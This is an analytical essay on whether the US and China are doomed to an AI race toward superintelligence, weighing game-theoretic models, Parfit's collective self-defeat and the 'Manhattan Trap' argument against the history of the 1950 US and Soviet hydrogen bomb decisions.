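*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, May 2026) models when a moratorium on superintelligence would be in each state's own interest. Because the United States and China are not equally placed, the model has one state ahead and the other behind, and each either races or pauses. It assumes a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe if the winner raced, based on surveys of AI researchers, and no chance if the winner paused. The paper then examines how bad losing control would have to be, compared with how good a safe victory would be, before a state would prefer to pause.

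For evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all contest with little room for luck, their formulas give two thresholds. If losing control is less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good, both states race. Above that figure, each will pause if the other does. Above about 8.9, each will pause even if the other races. These ranges correspond roughly to Cases 1, 2 and 3, although here they differ in how bad the catastrophe is rather than how likely it is.

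A smaller prize or more uncertainty lowers both thresholds. They fall to about 0.8 and 5.9 if the loser keeps 30 per cent of the value of a safe victory, and to about 0.8 and 2.2 if the uncertainty doubles instead. Roussel and colleagues describe this as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but in their formulas it works more like luck. When luck matters more, cutting corners does less to improve a state's chance of winning, so states have less reason to do it.

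Suppose one state is well ahead and would have an 88 per cent chance of winning if both paused, and that losing control would be three times as bad as a safe victory is good. The leader should then pause whatever the other state does, because it will probably win anyway. But the state behind can raise its chance of winning from 12 to 38 per cent by racing while the leader pauses, and it judges that worth the risk. Roussel and colleagues call this "subversion".

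Here two states with the same values and beliefs about the danger should act differently. If the United States is the leader, China has a stronger self-interested case for racing than the United States does. An American can't assume that a Chinese decision to race shows worse motives, because an American government in China's position might do the same.

The paper is a preprint, and two of its seven authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which organised a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree it can be built safely. This is a reason to look closely at the paper's more optimistic claim, that rising concern is making a moratorium more plausible, though it is no objection to the mathematics. The paper cites a 2023 open letter with over 30,000 signatories, opinion polls, and the declaration that 28 countries signed at the Bletchley Park summit that year. This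 evidence shows that more people are worried about AI, but not that governments now fear losing control more than they fear losing to a rival, which is the comparison that matters in the model. Rendall and colleagues note that the Trump administration still cites the risk of falling behind competitors as a reason not to regulate.

### If the rival is ambitious rather than afraid

Jervis's spiral model describes how each side's fear increases the other's. He contrasted it with the deterrence model, in which the rival isn't afraid but wants to expand and is looking for an opportunity. A frightened rival arms when its neighbour arms and calms down when its neighbour shows restraint. An ambitious rival treats restraint as weakness and only strength holds it back, so the policy that works on one kind of rival is dangerous with the other.

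The usual examples are the two world wars. On one common reading, Britain and Germany frightened each other into an arms race before 1914, though historians still argue about how aggressive Germany was. Few historians would say mutual fear drove Nazi Germany, Luban's example of a rogue state, since reassuring Hitler didn't stop him.

An ambitious rival may want to be ahead, not just safe. Suppose China valued a balance at 40 instead of 60. With the risks in Case 2, it would get 55 by racing alone and about 39 from mutual restraint, so it would race even if it completely trusted the United States to hold back. Premise 1 would then be true of China, and the United States would get 11 by holding back, compared with 18 by racing.

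A fearful rival and an aggressive one both build up their forces when their neighbour does, so it is hard to infer a rival's motives from its buildup. If China responds to American chip controls by spending more on its own chips, it may be afraid of being cut off or bent on dominance. The political scientist John Mearsheimer thinks this uncertainty is unavoidable, and concludes that great powers are condemned to permanent competition. But a government that can't be certain of its rival's motives can still weigh how likely each motive is and how much harm a wrong guess would do.

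Suppose that the risks are the same as in Case 2, but Washington moves first and Beijing can see what it does. If Washington races, Beijing will race too, whether it is frightened or ambitious, and Washington gets 18. If Washington holds back, a frightened Beijing will also hold back and Washington gets 58.8, while an ambitious Beijing will race and Washington gets 11. Holding back is then the better bet if there is more than about a 15 per cent chance that Beijing is merely frightened. The threshold was 65 per cent earlier because neither side could see the other's choice. Inspection could therefore justify holding back at much lower odds, assuming that a frightened government would believe what it saw.

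The rival's motives hardly matter in Case 1, where the risks are smaller, because even a frightened rival would do better by racing. In Case 3 the risks are larger, and holding back is better even if the rival is certain to race. An advocate who relies on the deterrence model therefore has to show both that China is ambitious and that the technology isn't too dangerous to race for.

Calling a race deterrence has a further problem. Nuclear deterrence works because a country can absorb an attack and then retaliate. Ash, in an essay reproduced in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, points out that superintelligence may offer no such chance, because if the other side builds one in secret, turns it on and keeps control of it, you have already lost. He takes this as a reason not to stop racing. But it also means that racing is an attempt to build superintelligence first, rather than a threat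 to punish China for racing. Such an attempt is what a frightened China would most expect of an ambitious America.

In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a longer lead makes the state behind less willing to stop racing, so a long American lead might not persuade China to give up. If the two states are evenly matched, each will join a pause once losing control is about 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good. When the leader has an 88 per cent chance of winning, the state behind will join only once losing control is about 3.6 times as bad, because it has little to lose by gambling.

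## Whether the racing argument defeats its own purpose

Critics often call racing self-defeating, but they use the word in two senses. The British philosopher Derek Parfit applied it to principles that, when everyone follows them, leave everyone worse off by the principles' own standard. Critics of an AI race more often mean that a country racing out of fear of a rival causes the other country to become the rival it feared. Either problem can occur without the other, since following a principle can leave everyone worse off even if no country provokes another.

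### Parents and governments

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, considers theories that give people aims, such as protecting their own children. He calls such a theory directly collectively self-defeating when it is certain that, if everyone in a group successfully follows it, each person's aims will be less well achieved than if nobody had. Because everyone follows the theory successfully, the worse result is not due to anyone's mistake.

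Suppose two strangers who can't communicate each have four children in mortal danger. Each can save either one of their own children or three of the other's. Whatever the other does, a parent who saves one of their own ends up with one more living child than if they had saved the stranger's. But if both do this, only two children live, whereas six would live if both saved the other's. Each parent does the best they can for their own children, but together they do worse for all of them. Parfit calls such cases each-we dilemmas.

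Governments can be in the same position. Parfit notes that most governments believe they should give priority to their own citizens, and that if they all do so, all their citizens may be worse off. The prisoner's dilemma in Case 1 of the earlier worked example is like this.

The dilemma arises because the two parents have different aims. If both aimed only to save as many children as possible, each would save three of the other's. Parfit argues that a theory that gives everyone the same aim can't be directly self-defeating. When a group's acts produce the best possible outcome, no member could have improved it by acting differently, so every member is following the theory successfully.

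A common aim doesn't guarantee the best outcome, though. Two states that want the same thing may each expect the other to race, and each may be right that racing is then the better response. Their shared aim is compatible with mutual restraint but doesn't ensure it. The same is true of national interest in Case 2, the assurance game, where each state does best by holding back if the other does. So Parfit's complaint applies when the technology is only moderately dangerous, but not when the danger is greater.

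### When both sides act for humanity

Aschenbrenner wants an American victory for the sake of the whole world, and a Chinese official could say the same about a Chinese victory. It isn't obvious that this gives them a common aim.

If the risks are those in Case 1, and an American victory really would be worth 100 to the world, a Chinese victory 20 and a balance 60, the best outcome is for the United States to race alone, which is worth 85. A Chinese government that successfully pursued the good of humanity would hold back. If it races because it mistakenly swaps the values of the two victories, the result is worth only 42, but the fault is in how China applied the principle of doing what is best for the world, not in the principle itself.

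But governments have to act on their own judgement, so under the principle, each should try to prevent the victory it considers worse for humanity. Washington and Beijing then aim to stop each other, and their aims differ just as the parents' did. If each values its own victory at 100 and the other's at 20, both race, and each ends up with 42 by its own estimate of the world's good instead of the 58.8 it could have had. Each has damaged what it was trying to protect, even though neither is selfish. Acting for humanity's sake avoids this result only if the two governments can agree on whose victory would be better.

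### What collective self-defeat shows

Parfit doesn't think that self-defeat always refutes a theory. Under a theory of self-interest, each person should do what is best for himself, and in a prisoner's dilemma each person does that. The theory applies to everyone, but it isn't meant as a code for everyone to share. People choosing a code to teach in schools would even have self-interested reasons to choose a different one. Parfit concludes that the theory "does not condemn itself". An American strategist who claims only that racing serves American interests can make the same defense. He can regret how the race turns out and still be right that his country does better by joining it.

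Parfit thinks morality is different because it concerns how we should all act, so its principles have to work when everyone follows them. Many advocates of racing make the moral argument that a government owes it to its citizens not to let the rival win. On Parfit's view, that duty needs revising wherever it is collectively self-defeating. Ideally, all governments should do what would be better for all their citizens, and each government should do its part if it believes that enough others will.

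With only two governments, "enough" means both. Under the revised duty, the United States must hold back if it believes that China will, but it need not hold back alone. Parfit adds that ordinary morality already supports conditional cooperation. If the two parents could talk, each would do best for their own children by promising to save the other's in exchange for the same promise. Likewise, a government that cares only about its own citizens has reason, in Case 1, to offer its rival a conditional pact. If it races without first making that offer, it can't be sure that it has done its best even for them.

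Budolfson (2024), in *Why Morality and Other Forms of Normativity are Sometimes Dramatically Directly Collectively Self-Defeating*, rejects Parfit's requirement that moral principles succeed collectively. If morality can be self-defeating, racing might be right for each of two governments even though both would be worse off for it. The case for offering a pact would still hold, because it depends on what each government already wants, not on Parfit's requirement.

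### How racing can create its own justification

Parfit's simplest cases assume that neither side's choice affects the other's. He therefore doubted that the arms race between the United States and the Soviet Union was a true prisoner's dilemma. Each superpower might start secret research without knowing what the other had chosen, but each could see the other producing and deploying weapons, and both faced the same decisions repeatedly. If one had held back, the other might have done the same later. Parfit also thought it unclear that progress in research alone could let one side dictate to the other, as Aschenbrenner expects progress in AI to do.

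The causal complaint assumes the opposite, that what one side does strongly affects the other, so a critic can't press both complaints at full strength against the same decision. If China will do the same thing whatever the United States does, American racing may be collectively self-defeating, but it doesn't provoke China. If China will respond, racing may be a mistake judged by American interests alone, and the critic doesn't need Parfit's argument to show it.

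Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that racing could become a "self-fulfilling prophecy". A country that races gives its rival reason to think it must race too or be dominated. It may also convince the rival, perhaps wrongly, that mutual restraint is no longer possible. A country that holds back can still use diplomacy and deterrence to keep its rival from starting to race, which is harder to do while running a crash programme of its own.

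Suppose that in January China would hold back if the United States did. The United States launches a national project anyway, and by December China has one too. The American officials who said in January that China would race regardless can point to satellite photographs of Chinese data centres as evidence. But the photographs would look the same whether China was always going to race or raced because the United States did. China's racing in December therefore can't justify the January decision. Whether that decision was justified depends on what the officials had reason to believe at the time.

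### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman find a different kind of self-defeat. They accept, for the sake of argument, the assumptions that make a race look necessary, and then argue that the same assumptions make it too dangerous to run. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, even over a nuclear power.
2. States are rational, know this, and care above all about their own survival.
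3. A nuclear-armed rival would therefore see an American project as a threat to its existence, and would have reason to attack it before it was finished.
4. A system that could defeat any army would be a mortal danger to its makers if they lost control of it, and they would probably have little time to learn how to control it.
5. The people who did control it would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies.
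6. Each state would therefore rather that nobody raced than race alone.

It follows that the contest is an assurance game rather than a prisoner's dilemma.

The racing argument's opening assumption is that advanced AI would give whoever builds it first a decisive advantage. Katzke and Futerman claim only that anyone who expects this should think loss of control likelier, and worse, than someone who doesn't. If AI improved gradually, rivals could build their own systems in time, or stop the leader before its lead became decisive. A decisive advantage is therefore most likely to come from a sudden leap in ability. Control is also hardest after a sudden leap, because methods that worked on one system might fail on a far more capable successor that arrived soon afterwards. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is overall.

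They consider three ways the United States might race without provoking a Chinese attack. China might not realise what was at stake, but then it wouldn't be racing and the United States would have no reason to race against it. The United States might hide its project, but its electricity use, supply chains and researchers' movements would probably give it away. Or China might hold off because it thought it could still win, but then the race would be close and the United States would have no time to spare for safety.

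Espionage creates a similar dilemma. If China can steal American models, it can keep pace with little effort. If American security prevents theft, China has more reason to attack, and a project concentrated at one secure site is easier to hit. China might use cyberattacks or conventional missiles, and its leaders might expect the United States to respond without nuclear weapons. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about an AI race in which the runners-up regularly resorted to direct military conflict.

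The fifth step concerns what an American victory would be worth. Advocates prefer it because the United States is a democracy, but a company, a project leader or a faction within the security services that controlled the winning system could use it to carry out a coup. A project run quickly and in secret would give Congress and the public little chance to prevent one. The risk of a coup reduces *L*, the amount by which a Chinese victory would be worse than an American one, while the risks of war and loss of control increase *r*, the added risk of catastrophe.

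#### How much the argument depends on survival

The sixth step is the weakest. Katzke and Futerman write as though any non-negligible risk of these disasters would make both states prefer restraint, but in the earlier example a lone racer had to face about a 41 per cent risk before restraint looked better. Their conclusion follows much more easily if states care only about survival. Once such a state is safe, it gains nothing from dominating others, so it values its own lead no more than a balance. With the risks in Case 1, mutual restraint keeps it safe 98 per cent of the time, while racing alone does so only 85 per cent of the time. It will hold back if it trusts its rival to do the same, even though a more ambitious state facing the same risks would race.

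Many advocates want more than survival. Katzke and Futerman quote Amodei's hope for an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the year the Soviet Union collapsed. A government that values its lead that highly may still be in a prisoner's dilemma. A government may also be in one if it understands what superintelligence could do for its army but not how it might lose control of the technology. The second assumption is that states are well informed about the military advantage, but the conclusion also requires them to be well informed about the danger.

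The amount of trust required also varies. Katzke and Futerman think inspections could provide enough trust even if they were far from perfect. With their illustrative payoffs, a state needs to be only about 11 per cent sure that its rival will hold back. The state that cares only about survival would need to be about 73 per cent sure, given the risks in Case 1.

They also give an example of a state that knowingly gambles with human survival. In it, the United States thinks it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one. It thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if it doesn't, and it considers that just as bad as losing control, so it builds. An agreement would change this decision only if it brought the chance of a Chinese superintelligence below 10 per cent.

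#### If the lead isn't decisive

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum question the military advantage that Katzke and Futerman grant. They argue that a country might need AI many generations ahead of its rival's, not just one, to dominate it, and that theft and sabotage would tend to keep the gap small. Automated AI research could widen the gap quickly, but it would also make it more likely that no human controlled the leading system, in which case no country would have the advantage.

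They add that reliable control would remove only one of several dangers. Someone could still use an obedient system to seize power, a frightened rival could still start a war, and people could gradually hand so many decisions to AI that they no longer governed themselves. Preventing these outcomes takes laws, treaties and institutions, and faster computers do little to speed up the work of building them.

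If a lead in AI would not be decisive enough for one country to disarm the other, China would have less reason to attack the American project. An advocate of racing might welcome that, but the United States would also have less to fear from coming second, and so less reason to race.

### What the winner does next

*‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, grants that the United States would probably beat China to AGI, since only one side is racing, but questions what it would do with a lead of a year or two. The victory would show every other country that AGI was possible and give each an urgent reason to build its own. The United States could sabotage their projects with mass hacking, bomb their data centres, or offer them access to its own systems in return for stopping. If it did nothing, it could have a year of rapid economic growth before the others caught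 up.

Gwern thinks governments would drift towards the easiest of these. He compares this to the position of the United States after 1945, when it alone had the atomic bomb. The mathematician John von Neumann favoured attacking the Soviet Union at once, which might in theory have preserved the monopoly, but the United States was never going to do it. Gwern also rejects asking the new AI for a plan, because better advice won't help if the government is unwilling to carry out any plan that would work.

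Aschenbrenner answers that the United States would use its lead to offer China a settlement. Gwern would ask why anyone should be confident that the president of the day would make that offer, or that China would accept it within the year. Mateusz finds that most advocates advise being first without saying what to do with the lead. He also doubts that superior technology lets a country impose its will without doing morally unacceptable harm. The few dozen to few hundred inhabitants of North Sentinel Island, in the Bay of Bengal, have Stone Age tools but have driven off everyone who tried to establish contact. Outsiders have also had little to gain by persisting, however.

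This is an objection to premise 3, that our racing makes the rival's winning much less likely. If the winner lets its lead expire, it has at best delayed the rival's AGI, and it may have hastened it by showing that AGI can be built. Racing might still be worthwhile for the delay, but then the advocate has to explain what the delay would achieve.

### The defenders' best replies

Defenders of racing can say that a country which holds back alone may lose. Parfit's parents illustrate this. If one parent saves three of the stranger's children while the stranger saves one of the stranger's own, the first parent loses all four of their children. Defenders who reply this way accept that mutual restraint would be better but deny that either side can count on getting it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum admit that a race may be hard to avoid without cooperation. In their sequence of payoffs, mutual restraint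 becomes better than racing alone only after they add the benefits of cooperation.

The reply is a strong argument against holding back unconditionally, unless the danger is as great as in Case 3, where a second racer only makes things worse. It isn't an objection to Parfit's revised duty, which doesn't require anyone to hold back alone, and it is no reason to refuse a conditional agreement.

Another reply is that a large lead gives the winner time to work on safety. This contradicts Katzke and Futerman's fourth step, that the winner would have little time to learn to control its AI. Suppose the United States would reach the threshold in six years by developing carefully or three by racing, and China will reach it in five. By racing, the United States gets there two years before China and can spend those years making its most advanced systems safe. Two years of safety work at that point might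 be worth more than two years earlier because, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum acknowledge, findings about weak systems may not hold for strong ones, and strong systems could help with the research.

Katzke and Futerman reply that a country developing AI twice as fast has half as long to study each generation of systems. Much safety research also involves testing for dangerous behaviour, which is of little use if the developer won't stop when a system fails. The United States would have to be willing to stop for two years while China gained on it, without knowing exactly how far behind China was. China would also have to wait two years without acting as its defeat approached, which is when Katzke and Futerman expect it to attack. A defender of racing therefore has to deny the third step of their argument as well as the fourth.

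Defenders can also deny that racing causes the rival to race, because nobody can provoke a race that has already begun. This reply depends first on whether one has begun. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum claimed in 2025 that no race to AGI was under way, and the evidence about China is still in dispute. But even a rival that is already racing can race harder. If an American project led China to triple its spending and abandon its safety tests, the project would have made the race more dangerous even if it hadn't started it.

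The reply also assumes that a country should join a race because others are in it. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, argues that this confuses what people are doing with what it is in their interest to do. Chess champions may be playing chess as hard as they can, but their strategy is mistaken if all the prizes are for draughts. She imagines several cities, each hauling a huge wooden horse through its gates before its enemies can do the same, when nobody knows whether the horses contain treasure or enemy soldiers. A city can't learn what is inside its own horse by watching the others haul theirs in. An advocate of racing who could prove that China had been racing for years would still have to defend premise 4, that the danger our racing adds is smaller than the harm it averts.

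## How the United States and the Soviet Union each justified the hydrogen bomb

In January and February 1950, the United States publicly committed to working on a hydrogen bomb and the Soviet Union secretly ordered its scientists to build one. Documents from both governments are now public, so we can compare what each side believed about its rival with what the rival was doing.

An ordinary atomic bomb gets its energy from fission, the splitting of heavy nuclei such as uranium or plutonium. A hydrogen bomb, also called a thermonuclear bomb, gets energy from fusion. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's *Technical Facts of the Hydrogen Bomb Relevant to International Control*, a staff report for members of Congress, describes fusion as the joining of light nuclei into heavier ones. The main fuel is deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. It fuses only at enormous temperatures, so a fission bomb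 has to ignite it. Adding more deuterium makes the explosion bigger, and deuterium is cheap. In 1949, American officials expected a hydrogen bomb, which they called the "Super", to release 100 to 1,000 times as much energy as the Hiroshima bomb.

### Research before the decisions

American work on the hydrogen bomb began during the Second World War. In September 1941 the physicist Enrico Fermi suggested to his colleague Edward Teller that a fission bomb might ignite deuterium. Goncharov (1997), in *Milestones in the History of Hydrogen Bomb Construction in the Soviet Union*, writes that their conversations left Teller with a decade-long "messianic obsession". Goncharov, a weapons physicist who helped develop the Soviet bomb of 1955, based his history on Soviet documents and published American sources.

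By the end of 1945, scientists at the Los Alamos laboratory had a design known as the classical Super, in which a fission bomb would set off a long cylinder of liquid deuterium. After the war there was little support for building it and many of the physicists went home, but the research never stopped. Mark's *A Short Account of Los Alamos Theoretical Work on Thermonuclear Weapons, 1946-1950* describes four years of calculations made before any presidential decision.

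Soviet spies began reporting on this research in 1945. That October, *The Times* of London reported the physicist Marcus Oliphant's claim that a bomb a hundred times as powerful as those dropped on Japan was now possible. Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the Soviet atomic project, sent a man to Copenhagen to ask Niels Bohr about it. Bohr said he believed a superbomb made of some new substance was "unreal". The Soviet leaders didn't entirely believe him, but they kept nearly all their resources on the fission bomb. A small group under the physicist Yakov Zeldovich began studying fusion in June 1946.

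Soviet leaders took the hydrogen bomb more seriously in 1948. On 13 March, Klaus Fuchs, a German-born British physicist who had worked at Los Alamos, gave a Soviet agent a detailed description of the classical Super, an early American hydrogen bomb design. Goncharov reports in *Beginnings of the Soviet H-Bomb Program* that Stalin and Beria received a translation in April and took it as direct evidence that the Americans might be making major advances. On 10 June, the Council of Ministers ordered a study of the hydrogen bomb and gave the Physics Institute in Moscow 48 hours to set up a theoretical group under Igor Tamm, which included Andrei Sakharov.

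Soviet leaders were right in 1948 that Americans were studying a superbomb, but they overestimated how far the work had got. Fuchs had told his contact the year before that he didn't know whether anyone in the United States had started to build one, and nobody had. The design he handed over was for the classical Super, which American calculations in 1950 showed would not work. Soviet physicists gave up their own version, the Tube, at the end of 1953. Despite the overestimate, the initial Soviet response was fairly restrained, as the order was to find out whether such a bomb was feasible, not to build it.

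In the autumn of 1948 Sakharov, a member of Tamm's group, thought of a better design, which surrounded a fission bomb with alternating layers of fusion fuel and uranium. His colleagues called it the Layer Cake. Teller had thought of something very similar in 1946, but neither man knew of the other's work.

### The American decision

On 29 August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its first fission bomb, years earlier than informed scientists in the United States had expected. An American aircraft collected radioactive air east of Kamchatka on 3 September, and President Truman announced the Soviet test on the 23rd. His advisers now had to consider whether the United States should make an all-out effort to build the hydrogen bomb, then known as the Super.

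The General Advisory Committee (1949), a panel of scientists chaired by J. Robert Oppenheimer, met at the end of October and unanimously advised against developing the hydrogen bomb. The same report also asked for more fissionable material and for atomic weapons that armies could use on the battlefield. The members gave the hydrogen bomb a better than even chance of working within five years. They objected to it because they thought no military target was large enough to need it, so using it would mean killing vast numbers of civilians. Six of the eight members present wanted an unconditional promise not to develop it. The other two, Fermi and Isidor Rabi, would have made the promise conditional on a Soviet one.

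The majority also answered the argument that the Russians might build the bomb anyway. They wrote that an American programme would not deter the Russians from trying, and that if the Russians ever used the weapon, the United States could retaliate with comparable effect using its large stock of fission bombs. In the racing argument's terms, they were denying that *L*, the harm of letting the rival get there first, was very large. They did not claim that the Soviet Union would hold back, though they thought it by no means certain to succeed within ten years.

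The committee's report went to the five members of the Atomic Energy Commission, who split three to two. In the commission's memorandum to Truman, *Development of a “Super” Bomb* (1949), the chairman David Lilienthal and two colleagues recommended against developing the bomb. Gordon Dean and Lewis Strauss wanted first to approach Moscow in secret about controlling weapons of mass destruction, and to build it if that failed. Dean objected that publicly renouncing the bomb would "grant to the USSR a potential monopoly", alarm Americans, shake Western Europe's confidence and have no good effect on the Kremlin.

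All five commissioners agreed that the Russians knew the basic ideas behind the hydrogen bomb and could probably build one in about the same time as the Americans. They also agreed that an American programme would be impossible to keep secret, and that programmes on both sides would intensify the arms race "in a new way". They accepted that a bomb too large for any aircraft could still arrive by ship, which might leave the United States more vulnerable than the Soviet Union, and that by 1956 the hydrogen bomb might not greatly increase the area American forces could destroy, compared with making more fission bombs.

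The Joint Chiefs of Staff (1949) told the defence secretary in November that it "would be intolerable" for the Soviet Union to have the hydrogen bomb if the United States did not. They also told Truman that the bomb might deter a war and would be useful in fighting one. Herman Wolk, a retired Air Force historian, describes the wider campaign for the bomb in *Making the H-Bomb* (Air & Space Forces Association, 2009). Strauss called for "an intensive effort to get ahead". Teller lobbied Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired the congressional committee on atomic energy, and argued that nobody could judge the military value of thermonuclear weapons until they knew more about them. That was a good reason for research, but it could equally have justified research on any weapon.

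Truman gave the question to Lilienthal, Secretary of State Dean Acheson and Defence Secretary Louis Johnson, who met him on 31 January 1950. According to Wolk, Truman asked, "Can the Russians do it?", they all said yes, and he replied that in that case there was no choice.

Premise 1 of the racing argument is that the rival *will* race whatever we do, but Truman asked only whether the Soviet Union *could* build a hydrogen bomb. A president can get from "could" to "will" by assuming that a hostile state will build whatever it can. Or he can decide that a Soviet monopoly would be so terrible that even a modest chance of it is unacceptable, which is roughly what the Joint Chiefs thought. Neither step requires evidence of what Moscow was doing. The two advisory reports discuss Soviet abilities but cite no evidence of an actual Soviet hydrogen bomb programme.

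Truman did not name the Soviet Union in his public *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* (1950). He spoke of "any possible aggressor" and said that the Atomic Energy Commission would "continue its work" on all atomic weapons, including the hydrogen bomb, until there was a satisfactory plan for international control. He did not order a crash programme in his letter to Lilienthal the same day, which one archive lists as *Page 4 from Truman. Papers of Harry S Truman. President's Secretary's Files* (1950). He told the Commission to find out whether the weapon was technically feasible, and left the scale and pace of the work to the Commission and the Department of Defense. He did name the Soviet Union in a companion order, reproduced in the National Security Council's *NSC 68*, which called for a review of American policy in light of the Soviet Union's "possible thermonuclear bomb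 capability". In March he gave hydrogen bomb research the highest priority.

Within days of the announcement, news broke in London that Fuchs had been passing atomic secrets to Moscow. The Russians were familiar with the ideas, as Truman's advisers had believed, partly because Fuchs had supplied them.

### The Soviet decision

By June 1949 Soviet scientists had drawn up a research plan for both the Layer Cake and the Tube, with recommendations for organising the work. Goncharov says that Beria then put off any new administrative decision for more than seven months, until the day of Truman's announcement.

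According to Goncharov's *The Race Accelerates*, the Special Committee that oversaw the Soviet atomic project discussed the hydrogen bomb within four days of Truman's directive. On 26 February the Council of Ministers ordered the construction of both designs. It wanted a Layer Cake weighing up to five tonnes with the force of a million tonnes of TNT, a test of a smaller model in June 1952, and a finished weapon in 1954. A separate order the same day covered the production of tritium, a scarcer form of hydrogen that makes the fuel easier to ignite.

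The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Soviet Hydrogen Bomb Program* (2014) gives the American announcement less weight and attributes the high-priority programme to the success of the first Soviet fission bomb in August 1949. This is plausible, because the success would have freed scientists for the next project, and on 2 December 1949 the head of the Soviet weapons laboratory ordered the recruitment of more theorists for the hydrogen bomb. But it doesn't explain why the government waited until February to order the weapon. Goncharov's dates fit much better with a decision that Truman's announcement at least hastened. The dates alone don't prove this, because Beria had had recommendations since the previous summer, and Goncharov quotes no minutes in which a Soviet leader gives the announcement as the reason.

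The Soviet government had secretly known a good deal about the hydrogen bomb for years but acted on a large scale only after the Americans acted publicly, as had happened with the first Soviet atomic bomb.

#### Why Sakharov took part

Sakharov turned down offers to join the nuclear project in 1946 and 1947 because he preferred to stay with fundamental physics. In memoirs quoted in sakharov.space's *Cold War. Hydrogen Bomb*, he wrote that in 1948 "I was no longer given a choice". The historian David Holloway said in an interview with the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History that scientists could stay out if they kept their reasons to themselves. The two accounts may conflict less than they seem to, because it was probably easier to decline an invitation than to leave an institute group that the Council of Ministers had just created.

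Compulsion was not the only reason Soviet scientists worked on the bomb. In the introduction to a 1974 collection of his writings, Sakharov recalled that he had not doubted the importance of a Soviet superbomb for his country and for the balance of power in the world. Dean had made a similar argument to Truman about a monopoly, with the countries reversed. Holloway adds that Soviet scientists after Hiroshima felt the real responsibility lay with the Americans, who had built the bomb first and used it. Blaming the Americans is at best an excuse for joining the race, since it doesn't show that joining will make anyone safer.

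Sakharov had reason to distrust the government he was helping to arm. In 1948 he refused to join the Communist Party because he thought some of its past actions were wrong. At the secret weapons laboratory he was highly paid and comfortably housed, but every morning he saw lines of prisoners with guard dogs walk past his windows. He worked on the bomb because he feared what might happen if only the United States had it. Later he came to dread that the leaders of the Party and the army would decide how to use it without giving its inventors any say.

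### The tests

Truman's order and the Soviet one both concerned weapons that nobody knew how to build. The breakthrough was a two-stage design, in which radiation from a fission bomb compresses a separate charge of fusion fuel before igniting it. Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam worked it out at Los Alamos early in 1951. Soviet physicists arrived at the same principle three years later. The main tests were these:

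| Date | Country | Test | Kind of device |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 November 1952 | United States | Mike | Two-stage, fuelled by liquid deuterium; about 10 megatons; not a usable weapon |
| 12 August 1953 | Soviet Union | RDS-6s | Single-stage Layer Cake; about 400 kilotons; small enough to be a bomb |
| 1 March 1954 | United States | Bravo | Two-stage, with solid lithium deuteride fuel; the largest American test ever |
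| 22 November 1955 | Soviet Union | RDS-37 | Two-stage, dropped from an aircraft; over a megaton, at about half its full power |

The order of these tests helps explain why both countries could claim to be ahead. The United States tested a two-stage design three years before the Soviet Union, but its device, Mike, was an experimental installation that no aircraft could carry. The Soviet device of 1953 was almost 30 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb and fitted inside a bomb casing, though its design limited how powerful it could be. The Soviet Union dropped thermonuclear bombs from aircraft in November 1955, and the United States first did so in May 1956. Goncharov, who worked on the Soviet programme and writes about it with evident pride, concludes that by 1955 the Soviet Union had drawn level and was in some respects ahead.

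Each side's tests spurred the other. A month after the American Mike test, Beria wrote to the leaders of the Soviet programme that the Americans appeared to have tested "devices of this type", meaning the Soviet Layer Cake design, and that everyone must make every effort to finish it. The Americans had indeed tested a device, but it worked on a principle that Soviet scientists had not yet found.

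Soviet physicists learned more from Bravo. News of so large an explosion convinced them that an effective design existed. They had already ruled out the Tube, and a Layer Cake could not have produced such a blast, so they concluded that the bomb must have had two stages. That March and April, they discovered how to make a two-stage design work. In Goncharov's account, the American success narrowed the Soviet search without any help from spies.

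### What fear doesn't explain

Both governments had motives besides fear of the rival, and both decisions can be viewed cynically. In Washington, domestic politics gave Truman little time. The Commission's memorandum describes members of Congress returning from a tour of the laboratories eager for an immediate programme, and scientists who had become "missionaries" for the bomb. The commissioners expected a public argument within weeks, fed by leaks and inflammatory speeches. Mao's Communists had just won the civil war in China, and the trials of Alger Hiss, a former State Department official accused of passing documents to a Soviet agent, were in the news. Renouncing the bomb that winter would have hurt any president politically.

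But most of this pressure came from the Soviet threat. McMahon wanted the bomb because he feared what the Soviet Union would do with one. Politics seems to have amplified that fear and cut short the search for alternatives. Dean and Strauss, who favoured the bomb, had proposed a secret approach to Moscow first. Truman offered to stop once there was a satisfactory system of international control, but he did not wait to find out whether the new weapon might help bring one about. Premise 5, that no less dangerous course would do as well, therefore went largely untested.

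Stalin did not have to answer to voters, and Holloway doubts that he feared an American attack in the late 1940s. He expected another great war in perhaps twenty or thirty years. In the meantime, he wanted to deny the United States any diplomatic advantage from its atomic weapons, which meant building his own quickly and refusing to look intimidated. Prestige mattered to him as a form of security, as it did to Dean, who worried about how Western Europe would react to a Soviet monopoly. Both men saw part of the danger in what others would conclude if their country came second, which a government can fear even when it is confident that nobody is about to attack.

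Momentum is clearest among the scientists. In July 1950 the Soviet weapons laboratory considered a much improved fission bomb with a force of several hundred kilotons. Its designers thought they could build it soon and that it would compete fully with the Layer Cake, the laboratory's hydrogen bomb design. The fission bomb might have been enough if the aim had been only to get a far more destructive weapon as quickly as possible. The laboratory's council continued with the hydrogen bomb anyway, because it would show that they had mastered fusion and could open the way to bombs of almost unlimited power. The wish to show mastery sounds more like ambition, though the prospect of such powerful bombs has something to do with fear of the Americans. The United States also built a large fission bomb, and tested it successfully two weeks after its Mike test had already produced a hydrogen explosion.

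I still think fear mattered most in the timing of both decisions. American scientists had been interested in the Super since 1942, and Teller had been pressing for it for years, but the government committed to it only after the Soviet fission test. Soviet scientists had a promising design by the end of 1948, but their government committed to it only after Truman's announcement. Ambition and momentum can explain why the designs were ready, but not why two governments that had been content with research for years both changed their minds within six months.

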